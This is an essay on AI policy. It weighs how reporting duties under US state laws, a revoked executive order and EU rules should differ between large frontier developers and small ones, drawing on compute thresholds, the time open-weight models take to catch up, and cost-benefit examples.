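# How reporting duties should be divided between large and small AI developers

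## What AI developers are asked to report, and how the duties arose

A reporting duty requires an AI developer to tell the public or a government agency something about its model, such as how much computing power went into it, what dangers the developer's own tests found, how the developer protects it from theft, or what went wrong after people began using it. In the United States, these duties date from a 2023 presidential order. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed their own laws, none of which treats all developers alike. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and found broad agreement on what developers of powerful models should do, but much less on which developers and models the rules should cover.

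### The terms

Training sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Under a rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in the Federal Register (2024), multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations.

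The figure of 10^26 operations recurs in American law. The 2023 order required owners to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of that maximum.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "foundation model" to mean a general-purpose model that can serve many applications, and "frontier model" to mean one of the most capable foundation models. Its eight examples, from March 2025, include o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, because officials need a definition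 they can check.

The two meanings cover rather different sets of models. According to CSIS, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train notable models, listed only three above 10^26 as of May 2026: OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and Grok 3 and Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI. Only Grok 3 is also among the eight. Epoch works from outside the companies and probably misses models whose developers publish nothing, so the mismatch may be smaller than it looks.

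A developer with little money can get a capable model by building on someone else's. It can use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. It can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further to change what it does, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it gains much of the ability at lower cost. Models obtained in these ways will tend to fall outside a law that counts only the developer's own compute.

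An earlier version of New York's bill tried to deal with this directly by explicitly covering distilled models if the compute cost at least $5 million. CSIS connects the clause with alarm over DeepSeek's R1, which appeared in January 2025 at a reported cost of $6 million (the full cost seems to have been much higher). Legislators later removed the clause, probably because other techniques could produce an equally small and powerful model that it would not cover.

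Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before its release. A report due at release comes too late to cover use before then. Phillips-Robins and Singer noted in *The State of State AI Law* (2025) that a July 2025 draft of California's law would have made companies publish risk assessments for models they used only internally, and that no major developer was doing so at the time.

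### Who tells, who hears, and when

Reporting means that developers disclose information themselves, while monitoring means that someone else collects it. The 2023 order required companies to report the results of their red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Monitoring could draw on the billing records of compute providers, the companies that rent out the computers on which models are trained. These records already show how many chips a customer used, of what type, for how many hours, and how much power they drew. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that such records can already be used to spot large training runs. The 2023 order also drew on this idea in its planned rules for cloud companies whose foreign customers trained large models.

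Developers' reports and providers' billing records each partly make up for the other's weaknesses. Reports depend on the developer's honesty, and Ansari finds that the American, European and British arrangements all rely on compute figures that developers supply themselves, with no independent technical check. Billing records are harder to fake, but each provider's records cover only its own business. They leave out work done in a developer's own data centre, and they do not show the total use of a customer who spreads work over several providers. Chip-hours also do not show what a model can do.

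Reports also differ in who gets to read them. California requires developers to post a safety framework on their websites, post a further report before releasing a new frontier model, and send other material to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to *California Enacts SB 53*, a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown. The rule Commerce proposed in 2024 would have kept everything confidential. Confidentiality lets a company tell an agency how it guards its model weights in detail that would help a thief if it were published. But outside researchers and customers learn nothing from a confidential report, and have to trust that someone at the agency reads it.

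The last distinction is between standing and event-triggered duties. A developer owes a standing duty on a schedule or at each release, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, California requires large developers to update their published framework every year, according to ZwillGen (2025), another law firm. An event-triggered duty arises only when something specified happens. Under the same law, a developer has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, according to CSIS. The distinction makes a large difference to a small company, because the yearly update takes work even in a year without incidents, while incident reporting takes almost none until an incident occurs, provided the company knows that the duty exists and can recognise the event.

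### From the executive order to the state laws

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control.

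The order covered planned training as well as existing models, and a model's capability is hard to establish before it exists. The order therefore based the reporting duty on training compute until Commerce could settle the technical conditions. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23, a threshold a thousand times lower. So the first American threshold already took account of small specialised models, at least in biology.

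Companies above the threshold had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the weights and how the weights were protected, and report their red-team results. The Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government collect information from industries on which national defence depends. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent out a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed that September to replace it with quarterly reports. Under the proposal, a company with nothing new to report could send a short statement saying so, and could stop after seven in a row. The bureau planned a separate survey for models built on biological data.

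In its Federal Register notice, the bureau estimated that "between zero and 15" companies were above the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the work would take 5,000 hours a year for all respondents together. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time. The department certified on these grounds that the rule would have no significant effect on small businesses. The estimates are the agency's own, and they are untested because the rule never got past the proposal stage.

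Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as confirmed by his letter to Congress, printed with The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Nothing mandatory has replaced it at the federal level. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that, because the scheme is voluntary, major developers may decline.

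In February 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a much more demanding bill, SB 1047. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Reporting was the smaller part of the bill, which would also have made developers liable if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms", required them to build in a way to shut the models down fully, and obliged cloud companies to monitor what their customers were training.

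Phillips-Robins and Singer describe the objections. The shutdown clause raised doubts about open-source development, since a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. Some critics thought cloud monitoring resembled surveillance and could let business information reach competitors. Others objected to the fixed compute threshold, which they expected to cover routine work as computing grew cheaper while missing small models that had reached worrying abilities through more efficient training.

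Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting chiefly to its compute threshold. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He still agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

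These complaints imply that the bill was both too narrow, because it left out small models that may be just as dangerous, and too broad, because it covered large models doing trivial things that need no special rules. Newsom wanted regulation to follow actual risk, which would in principle answer both complaints, but he offered no test that officials could use to pick out a risky model from among thousands before it did any harm. He also gave no example of a small model that was as dangerous as a large one, so in 2024 his claim about small models was a prediction.

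That argument has gained some support since. Newsom had asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what the state should do instead, and the resulting California Report came out in June 2025. In it, Bommasani and colleagues observe that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen since the veto, with DeepSeek's R1 as their main example. They add that developers were getting better results by using more computing power when a model runs, which a count of training operations leaves out. Both points make a fixed threshold for training compute a poorer guide to ability than it was in 2023, though neither shows that small developers have built anything dangerous.

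The California Report takes no position on any particular bill. It argues that because experts disagree about how likely the worst harms are and the evidence is thin, governments should favour policies that produce evidence, such as published safety information, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation, and a system for reporting harms after release. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds for deciding which developers to cover "often imperfect but necessary", and want lawmakers to be able to change both the metric and the number.

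Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed this lead. An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly described it as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations and as a "very light-touch approach" beside SB 1047. Liability, shutdown and cloud monitoring were gone, and transparency took their place. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the date it took effect. (The CSIS comparison has January 2027, a fair warning about relying on summaries of these laws.)

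The trigger, however, stayed at 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties fall only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier draft required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal if he found that "less well-resourced developers" might create substantial catastrophic risk, but that provision was dropped. The law Newsom signed changed how much the state asked of the developers of large models, but it did not address the most quoted part of his veto, his objection about small models.

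New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and by the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, its text had become similar to California's law. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also requires third-party evaluations. The European Union applies its heaviest duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models for them.

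### The problem of coverage

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) includes a finding that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Few people would object to that principle, but it is hard to apply. Officials deciding who must report usually know a developer's size but not the risk it poses, and size is a decent guide to risk in general but a bad one in some cases.

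If the state required every AI developer to report, thousands would have to file. Most of them have adapted someone else's model to a narrow purpose and have nothing to report about weapons or loss of control. Losing two months of one employee's time would seriously hurt a company of five, though it would barely affect a company like OpenAI. The agency would also have to read all the reports and could easily leave the one that mattered unread.

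Requiring reports only from the few largest developers takes far less work, and it probably captures most of what a government would want to know. But it leaves out small laboratories that have an efficient training method or a modest model built on biological data. As long as these developers stay below 10^26 operations, California's law requires nothing of them, not even notice of an accident.

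## How concentrated AI development is, and how fast capabilities spread

How much a government can learn from a few large developers depends on how many companies can train the most capable models and how long they stay ahead. If other developers catch up within months, a report on a leading model also describes the capabilities that many smaller developers will soon have.

### How many models there are

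The lowest threshold in the laws that CSIS compared is 10^23 operations, where the European Union's basic documentation duties begin. A training run of that size costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026), so a modest company can afford one. Epoch AI knew of 11 models above this threshold in 2020 and 81 by 2024. A year later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number at 324 or more, though some of the increase probably comes from better searching. By August 2026, the developers came from 20 countries and territories, including Bulgaria and Ukraine, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025).

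The EU's heaviest duties begin at models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models above that threshold and could not rule out that another 22 had passed it. About a dozen developers made the 33, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but also the French company Mistral, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

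The CSIS count from May 2026 is lower, at about 18 models. It includes the three above 10^26 and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. The number of models ever trained cannot fall, so the difference must come from how the models were counted. CSIS counted notable models currently on the market, which may leave out older ones, and eight of the 33 models on Epoch's list had no numerical estimate.

CSIS concludes from the three models above 10^26 operations that the heavier duties in California and New York would in practice reach only two companies, xAI and OpenAI. That conclusion treats models with no compute estimate as if they fell below the threshold. In May 2026 Epoch AI had no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest closed models (those whose developers don't release the weights) at the time. Some of these may well have taken more than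 10^26 operations, so the true number of models above the threshold is probably more than three, but nobody outside the companies knows how many more.

### The forecast to 2030

Epoch AI has also projected how the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will grow. It estimates the compute of the largest training run in each future year from investment, hardware prices and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models' compute will be distributed below the largest much as it has been since 2010, and multiplies the resulting share of models above 10^26 FLOP by the number of notable models it expects that year.

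| Start of year | Models above 10^26, median projection |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 |
| 2027 | about 30 |
| 2028 | 80 |
| 2030 | 235 |

The projected count for 2030 is 61 if investment levels off at about $30 billion for the largest cluster, and 528 if it climbs to $1 trillion. The projection counts a base model and everything its developer builds on it as one model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 therefore count once, because R1 is V3 with further training. A law that counted each release separately would cover more models.

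The known count is well below Epoch's projection, with three models in May 2026 against an expected ten at the start of the year. Training runs may have grown more slowly than Epoch expected. But Epoch extrapolated from models whose compute it could estimate, so growing secrecy would lower the count even if training runs had grown as projected. I think secrecy explains at least part of the shortfall, because many leading models have no compute estimate.

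### How outsiders estimate training compute

Training compute is easy to estimate when a developer publishes the number of parameters and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the words and fragments of words that a language model reads), and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations if the training data is about 15.6 trillion tokens. This matches Epoch AI's figure.

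If the developer does not publish those numbers, Epoch tries to estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed developers usually achieve. If it can't do that, it estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. Its estimate is the median across tests.

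Epoch checked this last method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch does not use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores also reflect the computing they do while they answer. Only nine of the 33 estimates on the 2025 list had Epoch's "high-precision" rating.

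An error of that size can move a model across a legal threshold. Epoch's 2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, while CSIS, using Epoch's data a year later, puts it above. Multiplying the earlier estimate by 2.2 gives 1.4 × 10^26. OpenAI presumably knows the correct figure, but a regulator relying on public information could not tell whether the company had left out a model it should have reported.

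### Who owns the computers

A rough calculation shows why so few developers reach 10^26 operations. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. It assumes that developers achieve 20% to 60% of that maximum and that a large training run lasts about 100 days. At 40%, one chip would perform 3.4 × 10^21 operations in that time, so 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips. At Epoch's price of $24,000 to $48,000 a chip, including servers and networking, the hardware would cost $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion. By the same calculation, a run of 10^23 operations would need about 29 chips.

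A developer can rent chips instead of buying them, and newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. But few companies have tens of thousands to rent out. A small number of cloud providers probably own a large fraction of all AI compute, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the United States dominates AI supercomputing and that the private sector owns a growing share of the largest machines. It projects that by 2030 the biggest could need two million chips and cost about $200 billion.

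AI development is just as concentrated by country. Poleg, who runs a public data dashboard, added up the estimated training compute of the notable models in Epoch's database and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The figures run to August 2026 and cover only the models in that database, not each country's whole capacity.

Even if only a few developers train models, many more people can use a model once its weights are on a model host such as Hugging Face, a website that distributes models made by others. Epoch's database holds over 3,700 models, but its search for the largest ones covered only the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, and it does not count the many fine-tuned versions of a model like Llama separately. Far more people therefore modify models than these counts suggest.

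### Why cheaper training does not remove the lead

It is tempting to think that as training gets cheaper the largest developers will lose their advantage. Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model in which they keep it. A developer invests some amount of money, *i*. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how good a model those operations produce. Performance is then

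p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h turns dollars into operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Both improve over time, so the same money buys a better model each year.

This has two effects. The "access effect" is that any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The "performance effect" is that every developer, including those with the largest budgets, can get better performance for the same money.

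Pilz and colleagues conclude that most dangerous abilities will appear first at the largest developers and spread from there. If an ability, helpful or dangerous, appears once a model passes a certain level of performance, a company spending heavily on frontier models will reach it first. After more improvement, a company with a moderate budget can train a model with the same ability, and eventually an academic or a hobbyist can too. By then the first company has advanced further and may have found other abilities that nobody else has.

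The model assumes spending stays constant and everyone benefits equally from better methods. In practice, the largest developers have increased their spending fastest and increasingly keep their methods secret, and both lengthen their lead. The model also assumes developers can use only what they have trained themselves. This stops being true as soon as a developer publishes its weights, and would also stop being true if someone stole them. The lead can also shrink on tasks where there is little left to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer helps much with that task.

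Specialised models are an exception, because a small laboratory could reach something new without following a large one, and reports from OpenAI or Google would have given no warning of it. Pilz and colleagues give the training compute of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as 10^20 operations. That is a thousandth of the lower threshold that the 2023 executive order set for biological models. They also note that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

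### How long the lead should last

Algorithmic efficiency matters most for a threshold counted in operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls g-fold each year, it falls tenfold, for example from 10^26 operations to 10^25, after ln 10 / ln g years.

Estimates of g vary widely. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates range from 1.8 to 5.3. Two studies of image classifiers cited by Pilz and colleagues imply values of about 1.7 (a 97.7% reduction over seven years) and 2.5 (a halving every nine months). The table includes these bounds, a middle value, and two faster rates in case progress has sped up.

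| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 | Years from 10^26 to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.9 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 5.3 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The last column shows roughly how long it would be before a developer with a few dozen chips could train from scratch what now takes tens of thousands. Even at 16x, that is two and a half years. The dollar cost falls faster than the number of operations because hardware improves too. Epoch expects a dollar to buy about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much computing each year. If g is 3 and computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, a training run would cost a tenth as much after 1.6 years.

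### How far open-weight models actually trail

The measured lag is much shorter. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. It found that between January and May 2026, the open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

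yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, got a similar answer from a different index. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But a lag in time can hide a large gap in ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

These figures may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. The private tests could overstate the gap, though, because testers often run open models through outside companies, which may serve them in a degraded form.

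In direct tests of cyberattack capabilities, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's February 2026 model on narrow hacking tasks, and about as well as its November 2025 model on longer exercises against simulated networks. This is a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at release, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 leading the open models (summarised in Epoch's *Open-weight models*).

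The cyber lag is somewhere between four and seven months, and the general lag between three and eight. I doubt the evidence supports anything more precise or shows a trend. AISI's figures suggest the cyber lag is shrinking, but Epoch's later estimate is at the long end of AISI's range.

### Why the lag is shorter than the arithmetic suggests

One reason is that the table describes a developer whose compute never grows, whereas real followers also train larger models each year. If they always use 1/k of the leader's compute, and the leader's compute grows s-fold a year, their lag is ln k / ln (s × g) years. With s at 4.6, which is Epoch's trend, and g at 3, a developer using a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 10.5 months behind, instead of 2.1 years.

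That is still more than twice the four months that Epoch measured. To be only four months behind on these assumptions, a follower would need about 40% of the leader's compute, and the best open-weight developers seem to have far less. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. It scored about the same on the index as xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, for which Epoch's speculative estimate is 5.0 × 10^26 operations, or 86 times as much compute. If better algorithms alone explained the difference, they would have to improve more than 3,000-fold a year, which is implausible.

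Perhaps the Grok 4 estimate is much too high, or xAI used its compute poorly. But followers can also gain capabilities without paying for all the training behind them. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists several methods, including distillation and pruning (removing the parts of a model that contribute least). Someone else still has to pay for the expensive original training run. Epoch's figures cannot show how much any particular developer relied on these methods.

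For a small developer, published weights matter more than any of these methods. A company with ten employees does not need to train a model that rivals GPT-5.4 if it can download one. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. By the table's middle estimate, reaching that level by training from scratch on a small budget would take more than six years.

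The lead time is longer than the lag between releases, because it starts when the ability first appears inside the company, sometimes months before the developer releases the model. Early reporting could therefore give a government more warning than the release dates suggest.

### What a government could do with the time

In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in AI cyber ability it has recorded, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, open-weight models of similar ability were due between August and November. Anyone who read about the April models would have had that long to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI has warned that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time.

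On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A software company that knew this was coming could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it, but a hospital has fewer options. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who points out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Defenders also benefit from open models. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help fend off an attack. But defenders need staff who can use the models.

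A lead this short makes the timing of reports important. Under the quarterly schedule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, a company that discovered a new ability just after filing would not have reported it for almost three months. If the lead is four months, the agency would have about one month left to read the report, decide that it matters and persuade anyone to act.

For general abilities, reports from the leading developers can provide much of the information that would otherwise have to come from thousands of small ones, because the small developers' models will mostly repeat what the leaders' models did some months before. These reports are of little use unless someone acts on them. Pilz and colleagues call the interval before an ability spreads the "critical period", and suggest using it to build defences with the more advanced models, or to restrict the other things an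 attacker would need. In biology, restriction may be the only option, since even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. A government would then have a few months to tighten its controls on laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA.

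## Weighing what a report is worth against what it costs

A few small developers may have something important to report that the leading developers have not already reported, but finding them would mean asking thousands of companies to report. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the reports cost and what anyone would do with them.

### Two meanings of "proportionate"

Nearly everyone in this debate wants duties to be proportionate, but they disagree about what duties should be proportionate to. The findings in California's law tie the care a developer should take to the danger it poses. Others want to tie duties to a developer's resources. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that a company with plenty of revenue can hire lawyers and auditors, while a start-up would have to divert money and people from its product. Both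 write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and so would gain from the exemption they want.

For most developers, basing reporting duties on risk leads to the same answer as basing them on resources. OpenAI is rich and has powerful models, while a three-person company that adapts an open-weight model to answer plumbing questions has little money and a harmless product. The two approaches conflict when a small developer has a dangerous model. Suppose five people train a model on biological data and find that it is good at designing toxins. They should report at least as much as OpenAI does if duties depend on risk, but next to nothing if duties depend on resources.

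A developer's lack of money does not make its model safer, and it may make the developer less careful. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, Louis Kaplow (2017) points out that fines and lawsuits deter small firms less, because such firms often cannot pay for the harm they cause and have less reputation to lose. This is a standard reason to regulate a hazard in advance instead of waiting to sue, yet the small firms it best applies to are often exempt.

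A developer's wealth alone is not a good reason to require it to report. A bank that trains a large model to sort its own paperwork could easily afford to file a report, but a government would probably gain nothing from reading it.

### The test

A reporting duty is worth imposing on a group of developers if, for a typical report,

p × V > C + R

where p is the chance that the report changes somebody's decision, V is the value of that change, C is what the report costs the developer, and R is what it costs the agency to read it.

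Under this test, a frightening report has no value if the agency can't act on it or already knew its contents. The agency would often already know them when a small developer reports an ability that the leading developers reported months before.

A developer's risk affects p and V, and its resources affect C, so the test accounts for both meanings of "proportionate". If the cost of reporting would close a small company, C includes whatever that company would have gone on to make. Whether a small developer with a dangerous model should report depends on the case, but if the danger is great enough, the duty passes the test even if it closes the company.

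A reporting duty can also help even if nobody reads the reports, because a developer that knows it will have to report may look harder for problems and fix some of them before reporting. This benefit counts toward what a report is worth, though it is hard to measure.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a standing report, including the tests behind it, costs a developer $1 million a year. In any year, each of six large developers has a 30% chance of having something to report that would change a decision, and each of 2,000 small developers has a 0.05% chance.

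| | Six large developers | 2,000 small developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of all reports, per year | $6 million | $2 billion |
| Expected decisive reports, per year | 1.8 | 1 |
| Cost per decisive report | $3.3 million | $2 billion |

Small developers together have more than half as much to report as large ones, but each decisive report from them costs 600 times as much. That ratio is the chance that a large developer's report is decisive, 30%, divided by the chance for a small developer's, 0.05%, so it stays the same whatever a report costs. At $50,000 a report, a decisive one would cost about $170,000 from the large group and $100 million from the small group. The 0.05% is a guess, and if it were 0.5%, the ratio would be 60. A standing report from a small developer would have to cost about $1,700 to be as good value as one from a large developer, which is enough for a short form but not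 for serious testing.

An event-triggered duty looks far cheaper. If a small developer owes a $20,000 report only after an incident, and the group's one decisive piece of news each year is an incident, the group pays $20,000 a year instead of $2 billion.

But a company also has to know that the duty exists and notice the incident. Suppose each small developer spends $500 a year on legal advice about the duty, and that without monitoring, these companies notice 30% of their incidents. Monitoring costs each company another $5,000 a year and raises the share to 80%.

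| Duty on the 2,000 small developers | Cost per year | Decisive reports per year | Cost per decisive report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing report | $2 billion | 1 | $2 billion |
| Incident report, with no cost of knowing or noticing | $20,000 | 1 | $20,000 |
| Incident report, with legal advice | $1 million | 0.3 | $3.4 million |
| Incident report, with legal advice and monitoring | $11 million | 0.8 | $13.8 million |

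The duty to report incidents that a company happens to learn about is still worth keeping, because even with the legal advice it costs about as much per decisive report as the large developers' standing reports. Monitoring is harder to justify, because it costs the group $10 million a year for half an extra report, or $20 million per report. That would be worth paying for a report that stopped an attack on a network of hospitals, but not for one that only confirmed what the agency already suspected. If monitoring cost about $800 a year per company, it would be as good value as the large developers' reports.

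Incident reports also usually come after some of the harm has occurred, so V will often be lower than for an early warning. The five people with the toxin model would have no incident to report until somebody misused it.

### What a lower threshold buys

Before the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made large emitters of greenhouse gases report their emissions, it compared several thresholds. *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2009) explains why EPA chose 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide (or the equivalent in other gases) a year. EPA expected about 10,000 facilities to report at that level. It estimated that a threshold of 10,000 tons would roughly double the number of reporters and add one percent to coverage, and that a threshold of 1,000 tons would increase the number about tenfold to reach businesses responsible for less than 10% of national emissions. These estimates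 imply the lower two rows of this table.

| Threshold (metric tons a year) | Facilities reporting | Share of US emissions covered |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | about 10,000 | about 85% |
| 10,000 | about 20,000 | about 86% |
| 1,000 | about 100,000 | less than 95% |

At the chosen threshold, each percentage point of coverage requires reports from about 120 facilities, while the next point would require reports from another 10,000. But EPA also rejected a higher threshold of 100,000 tons, because it would have left out so many emitters that the agency could not have understood some industries. For the smallest sources, fuel suppliers instead report the emissions that their products will cause, so the hundreds or thousands of small facilities that burn the fuel do not have to.

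A reporting threshold is easy to set for greenhouse gases because a ton from a small boiler does as much damage as a ton from a power station, and the agency had a fair idea of how much the small sources emitted before it asked them to report. With AI, one model from a small laboratory could matter more than a thousand others combined, so there is no equivalent of the 85% figure. In both cases, though, the cost grows with the number of reporters, while the information may hardly grow at all.

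Small developers' contributions may add up in AI too, at least in energy use. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*, estimate that variants of Meta's Llama 3 took between half and three times as much computing as the original. This estimate is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They count 146 documented variants, each taking at most 500 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics chip). Those variants total less than 1% of the original's 7.7 million GPU-hours, so the estimate would require thousands more of them. Their proposed remedy is more useful here, because software would automatically record the hardware, the hours and the base model, and add them to the page where the developer publishes the model. A standing report of that kind might well cost less than $1,700, though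 it would contain nothing about danger.

The greenhouse programme also shows how hard it is to value reports, even after years of collecting them. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end most of the reporting, which its *Supporting Statement A* estimates would save 2.6 million hours and $303 million a year. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on GHGRP Repeal* (2025) objects that the agency did not quantify what society would lose. Diana Furchtgott-Roth, in a comment for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replies in effect that Congress never identified a use for most of the reports. In the terms of the test, they disagree about whether the reports change any decisions. The agency had still not decided on the proposal by October 2026, when it postponed the reporting deadline again, according to The National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting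 as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026). Legislators writing a reporting duty for AI developers could avoid some of this argument by naming the decision that each report should inform.

### What reporting costs a small AI company

People who oppose state AI laws often quote alarming costs for start-ups. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (Richardson and Tanenblatt, 2026) collects several of these figures. Richardson and Tanenblatt, both on the regulatory risk team of the law firm Dentons, want a federal law to override the states' laws. None of their figures measures the cost of reporting on a frontier model.

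PerceptIn, a driverless-vehicle start-up, budgeted $10,000 for compliance but paid more than $344,000 for each deployment. Those costs came from putting vehicles into service, which has little to do with publishing a safety framework.

Richardson and Tanenblatt also cite Harvard Kennedy School researchers on a "compliance trap", in which a 200% increase in fixed compliance costs turns a start-up's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss. If revenue and other costs stay the same, the increase equals 20% of revenue, so compliance must already have cost 10%. Few small AI developers are likely to spend that much on reports about their models. The two pieces of evidence may also have a common origin. PerceptIn's founder, Shaoshan Liu, co-wrote *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023), which describes a "compliance trap" for AI start-ups and predates all the state laws on frontier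 models.

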